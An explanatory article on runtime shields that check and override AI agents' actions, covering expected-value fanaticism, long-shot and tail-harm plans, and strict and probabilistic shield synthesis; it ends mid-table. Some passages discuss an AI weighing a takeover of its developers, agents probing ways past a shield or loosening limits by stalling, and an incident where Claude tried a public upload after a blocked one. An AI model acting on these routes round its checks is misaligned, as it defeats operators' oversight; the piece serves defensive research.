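# Runtime shields that override AI agents pursuing high-stakes, low-probability plans

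## What a runtime shield is and which plans it is meant to stop

A runtime shield is a component outside an AI agent that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. An agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a drone's steering program or a language model that sends email and runs commands on a computer. The idea grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves what a system can and cannot do. The first shields for learning agents appeared in 2018, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), and early work applied them to computer games. Commercial products now use similar checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent and blocks those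 it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

Many shield rules address plain accidents, such as collisions. Stopping an agent from risking a great deal on an unlikely outcome is harder, because the gamble may be the best available action by the agent's own measure.

### Why an agent would take the long shot

Suppose an agent manages a $1 million account for a client, and its goal is to make the expected balance as large as possible. It can buy a bond that gains $10,000 for certain. Or it can put the whole account into a venture that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining $2 billion and otherwise loses everything. Expected value is the sum of the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, so the venture's expected gain is

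0.001 × $2,000,000,000 − 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000.

That is about a hundred times the gain on the bond. The agent picks the venture, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the client ends up with nothing. Longer odds do not change the choice if the prize grows in proportion. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of $2 trillion has almost the same expected gain. A long shot is a plan like this, whose expected value depends on a very large gain with a very small probability.

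Philosophers call the general principle behind such choices fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it by comparing two lotteries. The safe lottery yields a modest value *v* with certainty, while the risky one yields a value *V* with probability ε and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism is the claim that for any ε above zero and any finite *v*, some finite *V* is large enough to make the risky lottery better. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, since the risky lottery has the higher expected value if *V* is greater than *v*/ε. Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000, who can pay for bednets that will certainly save one life, or fund research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if the odds of success are 1 in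 10<sup>100</sup>.

Most people find that absurd. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, though, partly because our intuitions about small probabilities are poor (in one experiment, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk) and partly because the alternatives have drawbacks too. One argument is that it seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a far bigger prize, say 99% of the old chance for ten times the prize. After 1,375 such trades, a certainty has become a chance of less than one in a million. Anyone who accepts every trade, and who thinks that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, must prefer that tiny chance of an enormous prize to the original certainty.

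The usual solution is a bounded utility function. Utility measures how much an outcome counts in a decision, and a bounded function has a ceiling, so further gains add less and less. Suppose *u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−*w*/1,000,000</sup>, where *w* is the client's balance in dollars. The bond has a utility of about 0.636. The venture's expected utility cannot exceed 0.001, because utility never exceeds 1 and the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. The drawback is that an agent with this function must, at some point in the chain, refuse a trade that looks attractive. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

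In *Fanaticism in AI*, a summary of a research project, a philosophy student named Jake argued that superintelligent systems will be fanatical because they will maximise expected utility. A commenter replied that they might have bounded utility functions. This objection seems right, because the argument needs a premise about what the system values as well as how it reasons.

Measurements of risk aversion in current models are mixed. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 was cautious, valuing the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, the method's figure for a perfectly risk-neutral chooser. Most of the newest models tested were close to that figure, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. When the prizes were in dollars, the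 same newer models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty.

All of these were even bets, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that tiny chances of extreme payoffs still need study. The closest evidence comes from the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected payout is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) found that most language models bid only small, finite sums to play, which is not fanatical behaviour. But the game is famous, and according to the same study, a model may bid low because it has learned that sensible human answers are small numbers. An agent making an unfamiliar business decision has no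 such answer to copy.

### Long shots, tail harms and takeovers

A long-shot plan will probably fail, and the harm comes from the consequences of that failure. Other plans are dangerous in different ways, and a shield built only to stop plans that are unlikely to succeed would let them through.

Some plans will probably succeed but carry a small chance of disaster, called tail harm. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices. Someone asked the coding agent Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The role would very likely have provided the billing access, but it also permits much more, which becomes dangerous if an attacker obtains the role or a later command goes wrong. Bounding the agent's utility function does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If utility has a floor as well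 as a ceiling, a small enough chance of catastrophe counts for almost nothing, however bad the catastrophe is.

Other plans would be disastrous for everyone except the agent if they succeeded. The standard case is an AI's attempt to seize control from its developers. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay that proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, gives the example of an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources without limit, it values the attempt as highly as owning half the universe. If it has a steeply bounded utility function instead, it prefers a 51% chance of being paid about $394. The bound works here as it does against the long shot, but it no longer protects against a takeover attempt once success is likely enough. If the AI puts its chance of success at 99% and its chance of receiving the promised payment at 98%, no payment is large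 enough to dissuade it, because even an unlimited sum contributes at most 0.98 to its expected utility.

An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover depends on how capable it is. A weak system would be very unlikely to succeed, but a very strong one might be almost certain to. Such a plan can't be identified as dangerous by a low probability of success, but it can be identified by the fact that other people would regard the agent's best outcome as one of the worst.

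### Whose values the shield should use

A shield has to score outcomes by the values of the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. If the shield used the agent's own goal instead, it would approve any of these plans that the agent favoured.

If the agent in the trading example borrows another $4 million for the venture, failure costs the client $5 million, while the prize stays at $2 billion. The agent's score cannot fall below an empty account, so its expected gain is still $1,001,000. The client has to repay the debt, and so has an expected loss of $2,995,000. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses a related limit, in which agents must stop when their resources run out, and finds that the pressure to survive makes them more cautious in some situations and more inclined to gamble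 in others.

The shield needs the operator's attitude to risk as well as the operator's valuation of each outcome. In the original version, without the loan, the client's average gain in dollars is also positive, but most clients would still refuse. The shield might cap the probability of ruin, or judge a plan by the average of its worst few per cent of outcomes (a measure called conditional value at risk). Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that a reckless agent can also expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. An operator's values may leave out harm to strangers, and a shield built on those values would ignore that harm.

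In the formal literature, this separation is part of the design. Könighofer and colleagues describe the safety specification as independent of the agent's learning objective. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a commercial version, in which a second language model compares each action an agent proposes with the user's request and with rules that the company's legal or compliance staff have written in plain language. In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, so it can email them to the controller but not to an outside investor, whatever its reason.

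### States, actions and rules

A shield needs a model of the agent's environment to predict what an action might lead to. The standard model is a loop in which the agent observes the current state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures progress towards the goal. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise the total reward it can expect.

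A Markov decision process (MDP) makes this precise. It consists of sets of states and actions, the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only if the state includes it. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

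Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Each cell is a state, and the actions are flying north, east, south or west. Wind makes the result of each action uncertain. In a cell with a building just to the east, flying north takes the drone to the cell to the north with probability *p*, and into the building with probability 1 − *p*.

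One drone trained without a shield, in a version where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. It earned reward for delivering the package and lost some for every step and every crash. It learned the shortest and narrowest route, despite a fairly high risk of hitting a building, while drones with shields learned longer, safer routes.

A crash penalty can fail to prevent this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gains 1 point for a delivery and loses 1 for a crash and 0.01 for each step. A narrow route of ten steps with a 5% risk of crashing is worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.80 on average, and a safe detour of thirty steps is worth 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the agent prefers the narrow route. A crash penalty above 3 would make the detour better, but the designer has to know the odds of a crash to choose that figure. A shield can forbid the risky move without changing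 the reward.

A shield usually enforces a safety property, which is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone never hits a building" and "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" are both safety properties. "The drone eventually arrives" is not, because no matter how long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive.

A rule against long shots is awkward to state as a safety property. "The account never falls below $500,000" is a safety property, and a shield can enforce it by refusing any stake that could take the balance lower. But "the agent never takes a bet with a 99.9% chance of ruin" can't be checked just from the record of what happened, because if the bet pays off, the record contains no ruin. Judging the bet also requires the probabilities, which have to come from a model.

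### Before or after the choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent picks the one it rates highest. In the cell beside the building, the list might include west but not north. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, so if the drone picks north, the shield sends west to the motors instead. Only the post-shield overrides the agent in the strict sense, because the executed action differs from the chosen one. A post-shield is generally easy to add to an existing system, while a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Neither can help if every available action is unsafe, in which case Könighofer and colleagues see no practical remedy except to relax the requirement.

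Both designs have counterparts for language models. *MENTOR* (2026) includes a form of pre-shield. A language model writes its requests to outside tools one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the shield sets the probability of unsafe requests to zero while the model is still writing them. Google's check works like a post-shield. The agent's model writes its whole request, and if the request fails the check, the system replaces it with a denial message.

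### Evasion and open-ended tools

How much a shield can do about high-stakes gambles depends partly on whether its overrides can curb them without giving the agent reasons to evade it. Blocking a plan doesn't change the agent's goal, and if the prize is large enough, even a small chance of getting around the block is worth pursuing. In the original trading example, a trick that gets past the shield once in a hundred attempts has an expected gain of $10,010, slightly more than the bond, if failed attempts cost nothing.

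Current agents look for other routes when something stops them. Anthropic reports that after a block Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. But in one case, after an upload to an internal drive had failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the check had to stop that as well. Nothing suggests that Claude meant to evade anyone, but an agent that simply tries the next available route can still choose a more harmful one.

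The other question is whether the method works for agents with open-ended tools. It can work very well in small worlds. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tested a shield on seven controllers in a miniature file system with six tools and 96 state-action combinations. Without the shield, the controllers were unsafe in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, none was unsafe in any of its 150 episodes, so each controller's true rate is below 2% with 95% confidence.

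Nobody can write out such a list for an agent with a web browser, a command line and a company's passwords. Its shield has to work from a simplified description of the world, so it will miss any harm that the description omits. Stricter rules can partly compensate for these omissions, but the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) observes that they may also block harmless actions in unusual cases. An agent with open-ended tools will meet many such cases.

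## Shields that allow no risk at all

The earliest shields for learning agents were also the strictest. They block an action if a run of bad luck, however unlikely, could then force the agent to break the safety rule. Such a shield requires only the rule and a model of what can happen in the agent's environment, without probabilities. Before the agent starts acting, a program uses the rule and the model to compute which actions to allow in each state, a process called shield synthesis.

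### From a rule to a game

The rule must be written in a formal language that a program can read. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The delivery drone's rule is G(not crash), which means "at every step, the drone does not crash".

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the record of events one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. The drone's automaton needs only one other state, because whether an event counts as a crash doesn't depend on what happened before it. Automata for other rules must keep track of earlier events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must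 keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, so the automaton has to count the seconds since the valve last moved.

The next step combines the automaton with the model. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and leaves at 0 to 1 litres per second. The combined system has 602 states, such as "the valve opened one second ago and the tank holds 50 litres".

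The program then treats the combined system as a game against an opponent who controls everything uncertain. The agent's side picks the actions, and the opponent picks any results the model permits. The opponent wins if the system ever enters the error state. Probability has no role in this game, so a one-in-a-million result counts as much as a likely one.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Both thresholds come from looking ahead in the model and are not written in the rule.

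### Working backwards from the crash

To solve the game, the program starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. It marks those states, then adds every state in which each available action has at least one possible result among the marked states. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the set of unsafe states, each round computes

*D*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *D*<sub>*k*</sub> ∪ {*s* : every action in *s* has a possible result in *D*<sub>*k*</sub>}.

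In the states that the program adds, the agent has not crashed yet, but the opponent can force a crash whatever the agent does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie outside the final set.

Könighofer and colleagues work through this on part of their drone grid, where the drone can fly only north or east. Columns are numbered from west to east, and rows are lettered from south to north. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that flies north lands one cell north or northeast, and a drone that flies east lands one cell east or northeast. Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D and every other cell is clear. From cell 4A, flying north may hit the building at 5B, and flying east certainly will, so 4A is dangerous. The table gives the round in which the program marks each cell.

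| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

The program marks 3A in the second round because a drone there may land in 4B if it flies north, and lands in 4A or 4B if it flies east. It marks 2A in the third round for a similar reason. The fourth round adds nothing, since a drone in 1A can fly north and land in 1B or 2B, both safe. But the shield blocks flying east from 1A, four columns away from the building, because the drone might land in 2A and three unlucky gusts could then carry it into the building.

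The result depends on which actions the agent has. If the drone could also retreat west, all six marked cells would be safe, and the shield would only need to block moves that might hit the building directly.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one, because the shield always allows at least one action and every action it allows leads to another safe state. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it holds even if the agent is untrained or tries to crash.

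They also prove that the shield never blocks safe behaviour. It blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the model, the action creates a chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. Any other shield with the same guarantee would have to block that action too, so none can be more permissive. But "safe" is a demanding standard here, and many of the actions the shield blocks would have turned out fine.

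Both proofs hold only relative to the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won for the agent's side, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Including events that can't really happen is less harmful. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, show that a rule about avoiding bad states still holds in that case, though the shield may block more than it needs to. The designer therefore has to think of a rare disaster to include it in the model, but doesn't have to estimate its probability. The model also has to connect to the world correctly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of any state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle.

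### Tests in simulators and games

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method on robots in small grids, a simulated car driving around a block, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. The car's agent steered using its exact position and heading, but its shield needed information only about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. With the shield, the car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers, and the agent performed as well as it did without the shield. The proof predicts these perfect records when the model is right, and on the grids the model was an exact copy of the simulator.

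Most Atari games are harder to shield, because their dynamics are implemented in an emulator and nobody has written out a full model. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 42 safety properties for 31 games and checks six trained agents against them. Of these properties, 24 were violated by all six agents, and only four held for every agent. A longer version of the paper counts 43 properties and seven agents. Each agent played from 30 slightly different starting points, and a property counted as satisfied only if no run violated it. Agents passed in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. Some failures were surprisingly basic. In Assault, every agent let its gun overheat, although it only had to stop firing to prevent this.

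The shield in this study uses the emulator itself as the model. Before each move, it simulates the next few steps and forbids any action that has no safe continuation. Looking five steps ahead was enough to fix all the "shallow" properties, whose violations always result from something the agent did within the last ten frames. It did little for mistakes that take longer to cause harm, such as a bad throw in Bowling, where the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames later. For one agent, 26 properties failed in every run, with or without the shield.

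With 18 possible actions, a shield that looks five steps ahead may have to search about 1.9 million sequences, and each extra step multiplies that number by 18. The shield usually finds a safe sequence early in the search, but if it finds none, it allows the agent's original action. Looking only a few steps ahead would be a serious weakness against high-stakes, low-probability plans, because a bad investment may take months to fail. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a model learned from play, so its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

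### Tail harms and harmless long shots

A strict shield is well suited to preventing rare but severe harm, which ordinary testing easily misses. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to reach a target without hitting obstacles and selected five of the best. None of the five hit anything in 100 trials, but a program that analyses every possible input found situations in which each would crash. In a further comparison, a shield reduced the agents' collision rates from between 0.21% and 0.62% to zero, and changed between 5% and 11% of their actions.

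Average reward can also hide rare harms. In one task that Carr and colleagues studied, an agent had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. The shield blocked some moves that carried a very small risk of collision. Unshielded agents made those moves and earned about the same average reward as shielded ones. They seldom came to harm, so they had little experience from which to learn to avoid the moves.

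Almost every useful action carries some risk, and Könighofer and colleagues say that a method that doesn't distinguish improbable events from likely ones may be overly conservative. In their wind experiment, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on the longest route, all the way around the building, and the drone earned a lower reward. Shields that tolerated a small probability of a crash let it fly between the buildings. A strict shield also may not exist. If other aircraft might do anything at all, the drone's starting position can be dangerous, and the program finds no safe action.

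The same would happen with access to computer systems. A strict shield whose model included password theft would block the administrator role that Anthropic's coding agent chose. But it would also block nearly any other role that can change something important, because someone could steal the passwords for those roles too.

If the client's $1 million account must never fall below $500,000, the shield blocks the all-or-nothing venture however large the prize, because its computation doesn't include rewards. But the shield also stops the agent from putting the whole account into a bond if the model allows for the issuer to go bankrupt and pay nothing. The agent can invest at most $500,000 in the venture and the bond combined, even though the venture is a reckless gamble and the bond is almost certain to pay.

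A strict shield can stop a long shot that puts something protected at risk, but it allows any long shot that can't break the rule. The agent may spend $10 on a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize, because losing $10 leaves the balance far above the $500,000 minimum. The agent can keep buying tickets until 50,000 have lost, when the shield blocks the next one because it would take the balance below the minimum. By then the client has lost half the account, which the rule permits because it limits only the total loss.

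### Large models and hidden states

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the model, and models of realistic environments are huge. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, partly by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. But even a folder of 30 files, each of which may or may not exist, has 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible states.

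The problem is much worse when the agent can't observe everything. The shield must then track every state the system might be in, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the agent evading the robot loses sight of it, the shield may block the moves towards the door. The agent can then scan the grid to narrow down where the robot might be.

A model with *n* states has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible sets of this kind, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with *n*. Search methods that avoid listing every set can still solve small examples. Carr and colleagues computed a shield in six seconds for a rover that had to manage its fuel, in a model with 270 states. Across their six tasks, one type of agent violated the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with a shield.

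*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the quarters of a grid, and computes a separate shield for each. Each part includes the cells just across its border, so that its shield can account for where the agent goes when it leaves that part. The method handles environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could, but it requires an environment that divides neatly.

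The rule may also change while the agent is running, for example when a robot discovers new obstacles. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) computes a shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combines the relevant ones as the robot moves. The combined shield also has to block moves into dead ends, where the robot could escape any one of the obstacles but not all of them together. The preparation took a few minutes and each update at most a few seconds, while computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long as an update. To keep the guarantee, the shield treats everything beyond sensor range as unsafe. This precaution is reasonable for a robot in a furnished room, but it would stop a web agent from opening almost any new page.

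Recent software has made strict shields much easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a program that takes a model and a safety rule, computes the shield and connects it to standard training software. A companion library also writes the model for grid worlds. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and the shield allowed no risk of capture, whatever the opponent did. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and kept getting caught throughout training. TempestPy stores each state separately, which limits it to small models, and outside grid worlds users still have to write the model by hand.

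## Shields that limit the probability of harm

A strict shield treats the bond and the all-or-nothing venture alike, but a probabilistic shield accounts for the odds. Suppose the issuer of the bond has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going bankrupt. A shield that tolerates a 1% risk of ruin would let the agent put the whole account into the bond but still block the venture.

The odds also matter for the delivery drone. The strict shield blocked it from flying east at cell 1A, even though a crash would then take three unlucky gusts. If each gust has a 5% probability and the drone flies as safely as it can after that first move, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 8,400.

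### Measuring the risk of an action

To get such figures, a program computes *m*(*s*), the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state *s*. In an unsafe state *m*(*s*) is 1. In every other state it is the risk of the safest action, where the risk of action *a* is

*r*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s*′),

summed over the possible next states *s*′. As in the strict case, the computation works backwards from the unsafe states, but it averages over the possible results instead of taking the worst one. A drone in cell 4C that flies north hits the building with probability 0.05. A drone in 3B that flies north has a 0.05 chance of landing in 4C, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

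Designers usually count only the harm that could happen within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a shield with an unlimited horizon would be nearly as restrictive as a strict one. They used a horizon of 20 steps for the drone.

### Relative and absolute limits

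The first shields of this kind used a relative limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action *a* only if

δ · *r*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *m*(*s*).

With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any action. With δ = 0.5 it may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest.

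An absolute limit instead allows every action whose risk is below a fixed figure, such as 5%. In some states every action is too risky, so the agent has no permitted action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) solves this by allowing the safest action in such a state, whatever its risk. The table compares the two limits.

| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed, relative limit (δ = 0.5) | Highest risk allowed, absolute limit of 5% |
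|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | safest action only |
| 50% or more | 100% | safest action only |

The relative limit is strictest in the safest situations. If a perfectly safe action exists, the limit blocks every action with any risk, as a strict shield would. It loosens as the situation becomes more dangerous, and once the safest action has a 50% risk, it blocks nothing.

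An agent can also loosen the limit through its own choices. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.1%. The agent may pick an action with a risk of 0.2%, which leads to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.2%. There it may pick an action with a risk of 0.4%. Nine such steps bring the risk to 51%, although no single step more than doubles it.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of training games the agent won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent never won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep it from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues also suggest weakening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress. That is reasonable in a game, but it would be a mistake with an agent pursuing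 a high-stakes, low-probability plan, because the agent could weaken the shield by stalling.

### How small risks add up

Both limits have a more basic flaw. The risk *r*(*s*, *a*) is calculated as if the agent will make the safest possible choices after this action, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still break the safety rule with high probability.

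Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent on to the next step. The rule is that the probability of disaster over the whole chain must not exceed 0.1. If the agent takes B *n* times, that probability is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>:

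| Times the agent takes B | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.34 |

The agent may therefore take B only once. But an absolute shield with a limit of 0.1 allows B at the first step, since the agent could take A from then on. The calculation is the same at the second step, because the shield doesn't track the risk the agent has already taken. The shield never blocks an agent that takes B every time, even though that agent's total risk is more than three times the limit.

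A relative shield would block B here because A has no risk, but it fails in the same way once some risk is unavoidable. If two such choices lead to a final step with an unavoidable risk of 0.1, the shield calculates a risk of 0.19 for each use of B, which is less than twice the minimum of 0.1. A shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows B both times, and the total risk is 0.27.

A shield also fails if it assumes the worst about the agent's later choices. On the four-step chain, an agent that takes A first could still take B three times, for a total risk of 0.27. Because of this worst case, the shield would block even A, leaving the agent with no allowed actions.

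The natural remedy is for the shield to remember when the agent has taken B and forbid it from then on. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this in their review, partly because such rules are hard to compute and partly because they penalize the agent for past risks that caused no harm. The second reason has some merit, since an agent that has survived B once faces the same 10% risk the next time as an agent that has never taken it. But a plan to take B four times has a 34% risk from the start, and a shield without memory can't enforce an operator's decision to keep the risk of the whole task below 10%.

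### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory helps, but it can't always give a shield both advantages of a strict shield, which guarantees safety and leaves every safe policy alone. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, even if it remembers everything the agent has done.

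The proof uses a small MDP in which a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and an action that leads to certain disaster, and the total probability of disaster is limited to 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room has a 0.5 probability of disaster, so a fully permissive shield must leave it unchanged, whichever room that is. But a policy that chooses the disastrous action in both rooms has a probability of 1, so a safe shield must change it.

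Suppose the agent is in room 1 and chooses disaster. If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the permitted policy that chooses disaster only in room 1. If it allows the choice, it must block disaster in room 2 to keep the total at 0.5, which interferes with the permitted policy that chooses disaster only in room 2. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the shield cannot determine.

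The proof extends to other limits if the coin toss follows an earlier random step. For a limit of 10%, that step could lead to disaster with probability 5%, to the coin toss with probability 10%, and to safety otherwise. The total risk stays within the limit only if the risk at the coin toss is at most 50%, so the same dilemma arises.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore assume something about how the agent would have acted in the situations that didn't arise. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all of them, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

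The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken. Each choice adds

(probability of reaching this point) × (*r*(*s*, *a*) − *m*(*s*)),

and the shield blocks a choice that would take the total above the limit minus the risk that was unavoidable at the start. On the four-step chain, the first B adds 0.1, which uses up the whole allowance. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. For an agent that always wants B, the result is B, A, A, A.

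The pessimistic shield starts from the highest risk the agent could incur, 0.3439 on this chain, and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it. It allows a risky action only when the reduction guarantees a total within the limit. Taking A at the first three steps lowers the worst case by 0.0729, 0.081 and 0.09, to exactly 0.1. The shield allows B only at the fourth step, so the same agent ends up with A, A, A, B. Both sequences have a total risk of 0.1.

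In the two rooms, choosing disaster in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit. The optimistic shield therefore allows it in both, and disaster is certain. The pessimistic shield blocks it in both. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it can't guarantee safety. The pessimistic shield guarantees safety but blocks many harmless policies.

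The optimistic total also gives too little weight to choices made in unlikely situations, because it multiplies each risk by the probability of reaching that point. With a limit of 10%, an agent in a situation that had only a 5% chance of arising may choose certain disaster, since this adds only 5 percentage points to the total.

### Building a shield from experience

The shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated fall between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but would stop being safe if it allowed even one more policy. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the gamble only in room 1, and another only in room 2. Others divide the risk, for instance by letting the agent gamble with probability 0.3 in the first room and 0.7 in the second. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many of them, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

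Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which actions a shield should permit. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and a log of the agent's past choices, each with its preceding history. It goes through the log and permits each choice unless the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow exceeds the limit on the probability of harm. The order matters because permitting an early choice can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful later one. As the log grows, the result approaches a saturated shield.

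The online method needs no log in advance. It blocks each new risky choice the first time, then determines at the end of the episode whether to allow it in future. The shield must not change before then. If it changed after every step, it would immediately allow an agent that landed in room 1 to choose disaster, because no agent had yet done so in room 2. It would allow an agent that landed in room 2 to choose disaster for the same reason, and the total risk would again be 1.

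### Tests of the new shields

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four small environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries and a power manager for a battery-driven device. In each, they tested three agents (one greedy for reward, one trained to be cautious and one that acted at random) under three limits, for 36 combinations. Every environment had a perfectly safe policy, so the original relative shield blocked all risk. They therefore also tested an additive version, which allows a fixed margin above the safest action's risk.

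For the greedy agent, the table gives the probability of reaching a bad state ("harm") and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged ("allowed"). The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that uses only the current state.

| Shield | Power manager, 5% limit: harm | Allowed | Larger drone grid, 20% limit: harm | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
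| Strict | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 16.0% |
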